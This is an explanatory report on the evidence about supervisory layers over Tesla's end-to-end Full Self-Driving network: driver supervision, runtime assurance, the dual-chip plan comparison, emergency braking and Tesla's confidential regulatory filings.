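# What is publicly known about supervisory layers in Tesla's end-to-end Full Self-Driving

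## What is Full Self-Driving, and what would count as a supervisory layer over it?

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is software that Tesla sells for its electric cars. It steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways to reach a destination the driver sets, relying mainly on cameras. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, estimated that about 2.9 million Teslas had the software. The estimate appears in *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation into FSD. Tesla calls the product FSD (Supervised) in the United States. It has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

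Since version 12, Tesla has said that neural networks do the driving that hand-written code used to do. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so an engineer cannot read it like ordinary code to find out what the car will do at a given corner. This is why people want to know what else can overrule it. In this report, a supervisory layer is anything outside the driving network, whether code, a second model or a person, that can limit, veto, replace or stop what the network does.

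### Driver assistance and automated driving

Tesla runs two services on its driving software, and the law treats them differently based on their level of automation. SAE International's engineering standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). NHTSA adopted these levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, but the human must stay fully and continuously engaged in driving. A Level 3 system does all of the driving in some circumstances, with a human ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human ready to take over within its limits, and the people inside are passengers. A Level 5 system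 has no such limits. NHTSA calls Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speeds and area) in which it should work. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) calls the response when a car leaves that domain or a part fails "fallback". Either someone or something carries on driving, or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition". A car that reaches this condition by itself, for instance by pulling over, performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The 2021 revision added a looser term, "failure mitigation strategy", which according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) could include stopping in place with the hazard lights on when a person does not respond.

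Tesla describes FSD (Supervised) as a Level 2 system, and NHTSA adds that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times". The driver is therefore the fallback, and is also the product's most powerful supervisory layer. However, NHTSA is examining in its 2025 investigation whether FSD sometimes manoeuvres so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to supervise it.

The robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, carries paying passengers, and Tesla presents it as automated driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), on a petition about speeding in school zones, puts the fleet at an estimated 1,000 vehicles, a mix of Model Ys and Cybercabs (which have no steering wheel or pedals). The "automated" label determines which rules apply, but it does not establish that the car can drive without supervision. NHTSA's definition of automated driving includes systems that operate with a safety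 operator present, as well as prototypes that the maker intends to bring to that level.

Tesla plans to combine the two products. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the company now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only by adding those cars to the robotaxi fleet.

### One junction, two designs

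Suppose a car comes up to a junction where it must turn left, and the light is red.

A modular driving stack divides the work among separate programs. A perception module finds the traffic light in the camera images, classifies it as red, and locates the stop line, the oncoming cars and anyone on the crossing. A prediction module estimates where those cars and people will be in the next few seconds. A planning module picks a path and a speed, and engineers can give it explicit rules, such as "if the light is red, stop before the line". A control module turns the plan into steering and braking. Engineers can read what each module passes to the next ("light red, line 25 metres ahead"), so they can add a check between any two modules and, after a failure, find the module that went wrong.

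An end-to-end network turns camera images into driving commands without hand-written planning rules. It brakes for a red light because the drivers in its training examples braked for red lights. Some of its internal numbers must correspond to "red", but no engineer assigned them that meaning, and there is no obvious place to attach a rule. Such a system may also produce readable by-products, such as the traffic light drawn on the car's screen, but the braking command need not depend on them. Some drivers who complained to NHTSA about red lights said the car had failed to show the correct signal. That is much weaker evidence of a perception error in an end-to-end system than it would be in a modular one.

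A supervisory layer can therefore work in only a few places. It can check the network's inputs, such as whether the cameras are clear, or its outputs, such as whether a speed is permitted or a path would hit anything. It can also monitor the road or the driver independently of the network.

### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then the command to pull up. The student's instructor radioed three times from another aircraft with growing alarm, but the unconscious pilot could not respond to either warning. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled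 the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adapts to neural networks. The architecture combines a controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee with a simple, safe one that often does little more than stop the machine. A monitor selects which controller is active.

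It runs in a loop, many times a second. The main controller proposes a command, which Hobbs and colleagues write as u_des, for "desired". The checker tests a switching condition using that command and the vehicle's state (position, speed and so on). If the condition is satisfied, the checker passes the command through unaltered; otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

Everything turns on the switching condition, and the obvious version of it is wrong. "The car has not hit anything" is too weak. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has broken no limit yet, and no brake can save it. A state is safe only if the fallback, starting from there, could keep the car within its limits from then on. For a car at speed v that can brake at a rate a, with a stop line at distance d, this means

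v² / 2a ≤ d

With firm braking of 8 metres per second squared and the line 25 metres away, the fallback can stop the car in time from at most 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. If the checker and brakes take half a second to act, the car travels at its original speed during that time. The condition then becomes v/2 + v²/2a ≤ d, and the highest safe speed drops to about 59 km/h. A slower checker therefore has to intervene earlier for the car to stop before the line.

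None of this depends on how the main controller works, which makes it attractive to anyone running a neural network. Engineers verify the checker and the fallback, which are small, and don't have to repeat the work each time the network changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a paper from October 2026, describes this as a separation of "capability" from "authority", in which the monitor governs what the network is allowed to do, however capable the network is.

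Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only as far as the engineers' model matches the real vehicle. The checker must also know the state it is checking. To enforce a red-light rule, it must perceive whether the light is red and whether it governs this lane, which is harder than checking a single number such as distance to the ground. The checks in driving research are usually more physical. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists collision risk, staying on the drivable surface and whether a fallback manoeuvre is still possible. The direct evidence from Nesti and colleagues is also small in scale. Their fallback prevented faults in a laboratory pendulum and a small wheeled rover, which are much simpler than a car in traffic.

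### Weaker supervision, and four tests

Much of what people call supervision would not count as a supervisory layer in this sense. The cockpit voice in the F-16 gave a warning, which works only if someone heeds it. The instructor could see the danger but had no hand on the controls. Examples in cars include a chime when the driver looks away, an employee in the passenger seat, and a remote worker. For remote workers, the SAE standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle where to go while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes over the whole driving task.

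Settings are weaker in another way. A speed profile, which lets an FSD driver choose a gentler or more assertive style, changes what the system aims for but does not monitor the road and intervene. Fixed caps fall somewhere in between. A cap that holds every steering command within a set range, which control engineers call clamping, does override the network, but it applies the same limit whether the road is open or a child is in the crosswalk.

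Four tests sort the strong layers from the weak.

One test of a supervisory layer is whether it is separate from the driving network. Nesti and colleagues assume that the network and its operating system will misbehave, so they run the checker in an isolated compartment of the same chip, where a crash or intrusion in either cannot affect it. A safety check that is just another output of the driving network fails this test, however good it is.

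A supervisory layer is more likely to catch the driving system's errors if it has its own sensor, or its own way of interpreting data from a shared one. When two programs rely on the same camera, glare can cause both to miss the same lorry.

A supervisory layer may be able to override every command the network issues, only the speed, or nothing. Some layers can only end the trip.

The speed of a supervisory layer also affects which hazards it can handle. At 72 km/h a car covers 20 metres every second, so a check that takes several seconds may deal well with fog or a drowsy driver but be too slow for a sudden swerve.

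The driver of a private Tesla does well on the first three, because the driver thinks independently of the system, sees the road directly, and can use the wheel and pedals to override anything the system does. The driver does less well on the fourth, because a person who has watched the system drive well for an hour may take a long time to notice that it has stopped doing so.

### What the evidence is worth

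Information about Tesla's layers comes from five kinds of source, and they deserve unequal trust.

Tesla's answers to a regulator rank highest. They come from people with access to the system and respond to specific questions. Under the Standing General Order, a false or incomplete answer can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Tesla still has a stake in what it tells the regulator, though, and may have read the questions narrowly.

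Regulators' findings come next. An NHTSA defect case normally starts with a Preliminary Evaluation. If the concern holds up, the agency moves to an Engineering Analysis, a deeper technical study, after which it can press for a recall. It can close the case at either stage. A Defect Petition is a request from the public that the agency must grant or deny, and an Audit Query examines whether a company has complied with the rules. The notice that opens any of these contains allegations and early evidence, not findings. For instance, the school-zone petition rests on three links to videos, and NHTSA has so far decided only to look into it.

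Talks by Tesla's engineers and executives rank third. The speakers know the system, but they choose what to discuss and may be describing a plan rather than a product. Outsiders' readings of the firmware, the software stored in the car, rank fourth. They can show that a component exists, but much less often that it is switched on or what it is allowed to override. Inference from the car's behaviour is the weakest evidence. A car that stops at a red light may contain a rule about red lights or a network that has learned to stop, and someone watching from outside can't tell which.

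Crash reports might have made up for some of this. The Standing General Order requires a report whenever a Level 2 or automated system was engaged in the 30 seconds before a crash with serious consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital for treatment or an airbag deployment. For automated systems, crashes that cause minor property damage must also be reported, so robotaxi reports include scrapes that FSD reports leave out. "Engaged" also covers a failed attempt to switch the system on.

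NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the system version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. These are the most important fields for studying supervisory layers. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, updated in October 2026, found that Tesla redacts all three on virtually every Level 2 report, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Electrek is a news site that openly campaigns against the practice, but anyone can check the redactions in the federal data. Without the version, readers often cannot tell FSD from Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system.

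The public version of Tesla's crash reports does not show why two of its cars stopped before fatal crashes in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s, one in Florida and one in Arizona, that stood still in live freeway lanes until other vehicles hit them. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged and the speed was zero. The driving software may have stopped for no reason, which would be a failure that no supervisory layer caught. A supervisory layer may also have stopped the car because the driver was not responding, as its designers intended, but in a terrible place. Or the driver may have braked.

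Disclosure can quickly change what is publicly known. Tesla had also hidden the narratives of its robotaxi crashes until it released all 17 in May 2026, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* recounts. Reporters learned from them that a remote operator had been driving the car in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

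The best kinds of evidence are the most likely to be kept secret. Tesla told NHTSA in June 2025 that all its answers about the safety of the Texas robotaxi launch were confidential, Shepardson reported for Reuters. That August, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) stated that there was no public version of a Tesla reply in another investigation. In a later letter, Tesla asked for confidential treatment "in perpetuity". The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, Popa reports. The evidence that remains public is disproportionately talks, firmware and videos of cars.

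In the latest case, in September 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath, about how it had certified the Cybercab. Among other things, NHTSA asked how a vehicle without pedals meets a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Tesla has replied, but Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version contains only the sentence "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

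## What did Tesla say neural networks replaced?

Tesla has said a neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, most of which probably planned and controlled the car's movements. City driving moved to the network in early 2024, and highway driving followed that autumn. Tesla has said much less about the remaining code and whether any of it can alter the network's commands.

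### The 300,000 lines

The figure comes from Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on Tesla's driver-assistance team. 42how's *End-to-End*, a Chinese history of the software, traces it to him through Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk. Some accounts credit it to Andrej Karpathy's presentation at Tesla's 2022 AI Day, but Ashok Elluswamy had replaced him as head of Tesla's AI work by then.

In December 2022, Shroff told Musk about a project to build a neural network planner, which learned to choose a car's path by imitating human drivers. Shroff compared it to ChatGPT. The following April, Musk tried the new software in Palo Alto with Shroff and Elluswamy. Shroff told Musk that it ran ten times faster and could eliminate 300,000 lines of code.

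Tesla's cars already used neural networks at that point, but mainly for perception. According to 42how, planning still needed a great deal of hand-written C++ code in October 2022. Tesla's notes for version 11, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, are consistent with this account, since they name the camera networks alongside a "next-gen planner". The 300,000 lines were therefore probably mostly planning and control code, though Tesla gave no breakdown when it announced the change.

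Musk made the number famous in August 2023, when he livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S running an early version 12. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, recorded his words. Version 11 had "over 300,000 lines of C++", Musk said, and there was "basically none of that in version 12". He gave an example: "There is no line of code that says there is a roundabout". Nor, he said, did any line tell the car to slow for speed bumps or leave room for cyclists. (He also said that Tesla had trained the car specially for stop signs because regulators insisted.)

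At one junction the car almost ran a red light, and Musk, who was driving, intervened. Viewers saw no other safeguard work that day.

### City streets first, then highways

When Tesla began sending version 12 to customers in January 2024, it made a claim about city streets only, whereas Musk had spoken of the whole of version 12. Tesla wrote in the release notes that the new software "upgrades the city-streets driving stack to a single end-to-end neural network", "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes the sentence in full. The sentence doesn't include the number of lines that remained.

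Version 12 cars kept using different software on highways. This partly undid version 11, which had put city and highway driving on the same vision and planning software. According to Teslarati, Musk promised in May 2024 that version 12.5 would be a "single stack" and would arrive in late June. Cybertruck owners got end-to-end highway driving first, in late September, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla rolls out Cybertruck FSD v12.5.5 (2024.32.20) with End-to-End on Highway*. *Tesla releases FSD v12.5.6 with end-to-end highway* (John, 2024) reports that version 12.5.6 followed in October for other models with Tesla's newer computer. Tesla Oracle guessed that Tesla was still developing the city and highway software separately and shipping both under one version number.

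For most of 2024, then, the same car could drive through town under a neural network and along the motorway under hand-written rules. Because the software version is redacted in crash records from that year, readers often can't tell which was driving when a car crashed at highway speed.

The highway switch also distorts comparisons of performance. In January 2025 Musk praised the "exponential improvement" in figures that FSD drivers had collected themselves, in which the distance between critical interventions on highways rose from 85 miles under version 12.5 to 724 under version 13.2. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, pointed out that the version 12.5 figure included software from before the switch. The improvement since the switch was much closer to linear. In cities, where the network had been driving all along,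 the distance rose from 21 miles to 40.

### Versions 13 to 15

Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence for European regulators, credits that version with shifting FSD's mileage towards city and local roads. Since the neural network now handles both kinds of road, Tesla's later announcements have mostly been about improving it.

Version 14.3 arrived on 7 April 2026. EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14.3 Arrives With a Rewritten AI Compiler* (2026) reports that Tesla upgraded the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a form the rest can use. Tesla also expanded the stage of training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for good outcomes as well as from examples. And it rewrote the compiler and runtime, the software that translates the network for the car's chip and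 runs it there. Tesla says this cut reaction time by 20%. An end-to-end network still depends on a good deal of ordinary code like this.

Musk had promised that version 15 would be a "complete overhaul of the software architecture", according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla links FSD v15 on AI4 to push for unsupervised driving*. The first customers received it on 21 November 2026. Tesla wrote that it had upgraded "every part of the end-to-end driving network", as Faisal (2026) reported in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. The company says critical interventions are now 25 times rarer, but it has not published the baseline rate.

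In version 15, Tesla has begun to train an end-to-end navigation model on the routes its customers prefer. 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) reports that the model works mainly near the start and end of a trip. Tesla plans to extend it to the whole route later. For now, other software presumably chooses the roads in between.

Tessie's *Version 2025.2.8.3* (2026) shows that in July 2026 Tesla was still sending out an update containing FSD version 12.6.4 for cars with its older computer. A statement about "FSD" in late 2026 may therefore describe software that some owners don't have.

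### How Elluswamy describes the network

Elluswamy has explained the design to researchers in two talks at workshops of computer vision conferences. He gave *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* at ICCV in October 2025 and *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* at CVPR in June 2026.

One large network takes in video from the car's seven or eight cameras, along with sound, maps, the navigation route and the car's speed and motion. It produces the next steering and acceleration commands, which Elluswamy said in June are "the only two outputs". No separate stage has to identify vehicles or road edges first.

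The imbalance between input and output is enormous. Elluswamy's illustration uses seven cameras of 5 megapixels each and 30 seconds of history. At 36 frames per second, the rate Musk gave in 2023, that comes to

7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 ≈ 38 billion pixels

Elluswamy says the network takes in about two billion tokens, the chunks into which it divides its data, and outputs about two. With so much input, a network can easily learn a false connection. In his example, it might brake because tree branches are shaking, when the real reason to brake was something else in the picture. To counter this, Tesla collects rare and difficult scenes from its customers' cars and trains on them. That should make false connections rarer, but it can't show that none are left, which is a good reason to want a check outside the network.

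### The case against hand-written rules

Tesla used to build its system from separate modules, which Elluswamy concedes were much easier to debug. He says Tesla abandoned them partly because a perception module passes only a summary of the scene to the planner, which loses information, including the uncertainty in the module's estimates. He adds that the running time of conventional code varies with the branches it follows, while a single network's is predictable. His main reason is that driving is full of judgements that nobody knows how to write down. For example, a driver can brake for an obstacle early and gently or late and hard, and what feels right depends on the speed and the situation.

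His favourite example is a puddle. A Tesla on a two-way road comes to a large one that covers its lane, and the only way round is through the oncoming lane. A conventional planner would give each possible path a cost and pick the cheapest. Let P be the cost of driving through the puddle and L the cost of entering the oncoming lane. The car should go round when

L < P

L and P are easy to compare but hard to set. L should be close to zero on an empty, straight road and very large if a lorry is approaching or a bend hides the view. P depends on how deep the water is and how fast the car is going. An engineer would have to foresee all of this and put it on one scale, for puddles and for everything else a car might need to avoid. In the clip, the road was clear and the Tesla went round the puddle. Elluswamy's point is that anyone looking at the scene would know to do the same.

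His other clips include one of a Tesla waiting for a straggling chicken to finish crossing the road and one of a Tesla backing up to go around geese sitting in its way. A third shows a car ahead spinning out of control on a highway. The Tesla starts to brake, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, while that car is still moving away from the Tesla's path. The car then hits the barrier and bounces back into the lane. A program that looked only for paths about to cross would have reacted later.

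Tesla picked these clips, so they don't show how often the network gets such things wrong. They are fair evidence that learned judgement can drive better than rules can, but weaker evidence against using rules to *check* the driving. A blanket ban on entering the oncoming lane would have prevented the puddle manoeuvre. But a runtime-assurance checker of the kind used in aircraft would only need to determine whether the car could still get back to safety if something came the other way, as it could on that empty road, and not whether the puddle was worth avoiding. With the spinning car, a crude checker would not have intervened while the network braked early. Elluswamy discussed rules as a way to drive, but he didn't discuss using them to limit a network that drives in either talk.

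### What the inspectable outputs are for

An end-to-end network doesn't have to be completely opaque. Engineers can have Tesla's model mark the vehicles, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries it has detected, or explain a decision in plain language. It can also build a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene that engineers can view from any side. If a car parks too close to another car, they can check the reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the gap.

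Elluswamy describes debugging more clearly than any other use of these outputs. It is harder to establish whether they also matter while the car is driving. In October 2025 he said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions" and called everything else auxiliary, though he allowed that the auxiliary outputs can help the network choose the right action. He also said that "we shouldn't need all of this to drive the car in real time", but that the model could reason for longer when a situation called for it. Reasoning longer all the time would make the car too slow to react.

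By June 2026 Elluswamy was putting more weight on these outputs, comparing them to "reasoning traces that help produce the correct action". He showed an example in which the model reasoned in words that cones had closed the road ahead and that it needed another route. He said this is how Tesla can make guarantees about rare situations. He did not say whether the software in customers' cars generates such reasoning, or how often.

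"Guarantee" is a strong word for this. Suppose the car is approaching a red light, and the network correctly marks the light as red but commands the car to accelerate. A short piece of ordinary code could detect the contradiction and brake. Elluswamy described engineers making this kind of comparison after a mistake, to find out what the network had failed to understand, but he didn't describe a part of the car that makes the comparison in time to prevent the mistake. And if the network failed to detect the light, its command and its explanation could agree and both be wrong.

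Tesla does a lot of testing before it releases software. It has trained a second network to generate realistic video from all eight cameras, which changes as the driving network steers and brakes. Engineers use this simulator to replay old failures. In one, a Tesla came too close to a person walking a dog at night and its driver took over; in the replay, newer software gives them more room. Engineers can also add hazards, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. This testing may improve the driving network, but the simulator does not run in the car, so it cannot stop the network from making a new mistake on the road.

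Version 15 also gives the driver a new display, Tesla Reality View, which redraws the street around the car and shows where FSD plans to turn or park. This could help the driver catch a bad plan early. Musk has said that owners can tap a spot on the display to send the car there. But Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that nothing happened when the early tester Sawyer Merritt tapped a different parking space. Merritt had to switch to manual, select the space and turn FSD back on.

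### What the claims leave room for

Musk's remark about the roundabout concerns planning. It means that no programmer told version 12 what a roundabout is or how to drive around one. The software could still include code that caps the steering angle, decides which of two modules has control, or brakes hard before a collision.

Tesla's documents suggest that some code of this kind exists. In *Article 39*, the company reports that automatic emergency braking activates 74–84% less often under FSD than when people drive Teslas with active safety features. This implies that emergency braking still sometimes activates while FSD is driving. Tesla lists it among the car's active safety features but doesn't explain there whether it can overrule the driving network or whether it relies on the same view of the road. The company also describes a sequence that slows the car to a stop if an inattentive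 driver ignores every warning. It includes "context-aware system limits" in what makes FSD safe, but doesn't explain in that passage what they limit.

Tesla's notes for version 12.6, the release for older computers, advertised a "redesigned controller for smoother, more accurate tracking" (Not Tesla App, *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)*). "Controller" usually means the control stage of a modular stack, which follows a path planned elsewhere. Tesla's European page likewise refers to a "driving trajectory". If the network on those cars plans a path and a separate controller follows it, a fixed limit could naturally sit between them. That would differ from Elluswamy's account, in which the network issues the steering and acceleration itself. But "controller" is a loose term, and Tesla may have meant another part of the network.

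"End-to-end" does not rule out separate parts either. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Tesla's main robotaxi rival, says the phrase describes how engineers train a system, not how they divide it up. During training, the error in the final action passes back through every part, and all of them are adjusted together. Waymo trains its own three-part system this way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which quotes Anguelov, raises the possibility that Tesla plays down its modules because investors like the idea of a single network. An engineer told 42how that Tesla had very likely rearranged its earlier software rather than started from nothing. Neither suspicion rests on inside evidence, but both are reasonable.

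Elluswamy came closest to describing a checker in the June 2026 talk. Each car's computer has two main chips, with separate power supplies and sensor connections, so that one can drive if the other fails. Each chip runs a copy of the neural networks, and he said the copies "sort of cross check each other". This is useful protection against a broken chip, but much weaker protection against a bad decision, because two copies of a network that see the same scene will tend to make the same mistake. He added that when both chips are healthy, Tesla uses the pair "to provide higher levels of intelligence". If that means the chips split the work, there is less duplicated work to compare. He did not say what the chips check, or what the car does when they disagree.

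## What do firmware, chip and patent evidence show running beside the driving network?

Elluswamy has said that Tesla's two chips "sort of cross check each other." Tesla described such a check in some detail in 2019, when it launched its own driving computer, and people who read its software have since reported what the second chip was actually doing. Those accounts and what is known about automatic emergency braking make up most of the public evidence about code running beside the driving network. None of it shows a component that judges whether the network has made a good decision.

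### What greentheonly found

Much of what outsiders know about Tesla's software comes from one hacker, who posts as greentheonly, or "green". Someone who unpacks a software update can often see which programs start on which chip. Working out what a program does is much harder, because a compiler has turned its source code into machine instructions.

In December 2020, greentheonly reported that Tesla was moving some driving decisions from C++ code to neural networks. According to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla is migrating from programming logic to Neural Net*, hand-written logic still decided questions such as who has right of way. Greentheonly thought Tesla was making the change gradually, probably starting with the function that guesses right of way. The article includes no file names or code, so the claim depends on greentheonly's reading of the software.

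That was three years before customers got version 12. If green was right, version 12 finished a migration that was already well under way, which fits what an engineer told 42how about Tesla rearranging its earlier software. If Tesla replaced a right-of-way rule with a network, it could have kept the old rule as a check on the network or deleted it. Nobody outside Tesla has shown which it did.

There is little evidence for version 12 and later. Electrek's *Tesla needs to come clean about HW3* (2024) reports green's main finding from this period, which is that Tesla began running some new networks on the second chip of Hardware 3 (HW3), the computer it introduced in 2019. This began in late 2023, just before version 12 reached customers. Tesla had originally meant the second chip as a spare. Electrek does not name the networks.

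No known analysis of firmware from version 12 onwards has found a program that can veto the driving network, or a file of limits on its steering and braking. This is only weak evidence that neither exists, because few people examine the firmware and they publish what interests them.

### The 2,000 to 3,000 lines

The claim, repeated online, that version 12 retains 2,000 to 3,000 lines of hand-written code has no traceable source. Tesla's release notes, including those in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.5.2*, give the number of lines that the network replaced on city streets, and Musk said only that "basically none" remained. The remaining lines can't be counted from firmware either, because a compiled program doesn't preserve its source lines, so the number would have to come from Tesla.

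It also can't be a count of all the code in the driving computer, which has to run an operating system and handle eight cameras. At most it could cover a narrow part, such as the code that plans the car's path.

Even a correct count would reveal little about supervision. Code that clamps a steering command between −limit and +limit can fit on one line:

command = min(max(command, −limit), limit)

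Three thousand lines would leave plenty of room for a serious checker, and three hundred thousand might not include one.

The fullest description of a checker in Tesla's cars is in *Tesla FSD Perception* (2026), a long online compilation. It describes a "safety monitor" in ordinary C++ that caps the network's steering and acceleration and lets emergency braking override the network, and a "Safety Shield" in version 13 that asks the driver to take over when the network's confidence drops below about 85%. It cites no Tesla document that a reader could check for either one. For the safety monitor, it quotes a remark about "legacy code" from Tesla's release notes without saying which release. Elsewhere it illustrates Tesla's image processing with a patent that it says another company filed. The safety monitor is a sensible design and Tesla may well have something like it, but the compilation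 isn't evidence that it does.

### Two plans and a small processor

Tesla presented its HW3 computer to investors on 22 April 2019. It sits behind the glove compartment and has two identical chips, each with its own power supply, memory, storage and operating system. Four of the car's eight cameras draw power from one supply and four from the other, but both chips receive video from all eight. The cameras' views overlap, so losing one supply should not leave one side of the car without camera coverage.

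Pete Bannon, one of the leaders of the chip project, said the second chip was for checking the driving plan. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful* quotes him as saying that the two chips exchange their own versions of the plan "and make sure they're the same". If the plans agree, the car acts on them.

WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, which draws on Tesla's presentations and on correspondence with the company, describes the control loop. Both chips receive the same video and other sensor readings at the same time, and each plans the car's next actions in detail. A small safety processor compares the plans and controls whether commands reach the actuators, which steer, accelerate and brake the car. If the plans match, the car carries them out. The computer then uses its sensors to check that the car did what the command required, and the loop repeats.

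The safety processor has two cores that work in lockstep, running the same instructions on the same data at the same time while a circuit compares the results. If a fault flips a bit in one core, the results differ, which shows that the processor's answer is unreliable. Arm's *Comparing lock step redundant execution versus split lock technologies* describes a related design, a "safety island" with its own clock and power supply. Fast processors do the heavy computing, and the island makes the final decision and acts on it. The fast processors then need less fault detection of their own, but the system is more complex and the check is coarser, because the island checks only the finished results and not every step that led to them.

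Tesla's engineers presented the computer again that August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. The slides, by Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, list "dual redundant" chips and show a block for safety and security, but their text doesn't mention comparing plans. According to Cutress (2019), who covered the talk live in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, the speakers said that the two chips' plans are compared and that, when the plans agree, one chip acts as master and the other validates the action.

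The comparison is well documented as a design, but the safety processor's role in it is less clear. WikiChip says the processor compares the plans itself. Perspectives' *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, an engineer's notes on the April event, concludes that the chips first exchange results to detect errors and then pass the final plan to the safety system for validation. WikiChip says the processor also determines whether it is "safe to drive the actuators". Tesla has not published this test. It could check the plan against physical limits, such as how hard the car can turn at its current speed, which would make the processor a real supervisory layer, or it could just confirm that both chips are healthy.

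At Hot Chips, someone asked what happens when the chips disagree. Cutress recorded the answer as "We have a high framerate", followed by a remark that losing one frame does not affect performance. This suggests that the car skips the disputed plan and waits for the next one. At 36 frames per second, the rate Musk gave for version 12, a car at 72 km/h travels 56 centimetres during each frame of about 28 milliseconds, so a brief glitch would do no harm.

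A chip that keeps getting the answer wrong is a more serious problem, because the same car travels 20 metres for every second without an agreed plan. Readers of Perspectives raised this in the comments. The blog suggested that the computer should always have a plan ready for stopping somewhere safe, and carry it out if it couldn't validate a new one. That plan would serve as the fallback controller of a Simplex architecture. The blog noted that Tesla had not said what the car does instead.

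### Why two matching plans can both be wrong

Suppose both chips run the same network, f, on the same input, x. Each chip may also add an error of its own, e, because of a hardware fault:

plan A = f(x) + e_A

plan B = f(x) + e_B

plan A − plan B = e_A − e_B

The network's decision, f(x), cancels out, so if both chips are working properly, the difference is zero whether the decision is to stop at the red light or drive through it. The comparison can therefore detect a broken chip, but it can't show whether the decision is a good one.

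The check is still worth having, because two chips are very unlikely to suffer the same hardware fault at the same moment.

Running more copies of the driving network doesn't help catch its bad decisions, because every copy would make the same mistakes. Teslarati describes a Tesla patent for several processors working in parallel, each of which produces "substantially the same output" when it is operating correctly. If one fails, or has a temporary error because it is overloaded, the system switches to another. The patent repeatedly uses three processors as its example. When two chips produce different plans, it may not be clear which chip is wrong, but a third could let the system choose the plan that two of them agree on. The patent shows only that Tesla considered this design, since companies patent many things they never build.

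To catch a bad decision, the second chip would have to run something different from the first, such as a network trained in another way or a simple program that works out whether the car can still stop. Tesla could not then require the two plans to match, because two good drivers may choose slightly different speeds or pass a parked van at different distances. The second chip would have to check whether the first chip's plan was acceptable, and someone would have to define "acceptable". That definition is again the switching condition of runtime assurance, and it is much harder to write than a test for equality.

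### What the second chip has done since 2019

The second chip seems to have done nothing in customers' cars until late 2019, although Bannon had described the computer comparing the two chips' plans in the present tense that April, a month after Tesla began shipping it. Greentheonly examined the software image of update 19.40.50.1, from late 2019, and found that the second chip now started a full copy of the Autopilot software. Until then it had been stuck in what Greentheonly called a "do nothing" loop, according to Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3's Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update*. This does not establish that the car compared the two copies' plans, because Greentheonly saw only that the software started, and Teslarati cautioned that the rest was theory.

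At Hot Chips, Tesla's engineers said they had designed the two chips to run either redundantly or separately, according to McLellan (2019), in *HOT CHIPS*. In Cutress's notes, they also said that they had designed mainly for safety, but that the software team could use the pair either way.

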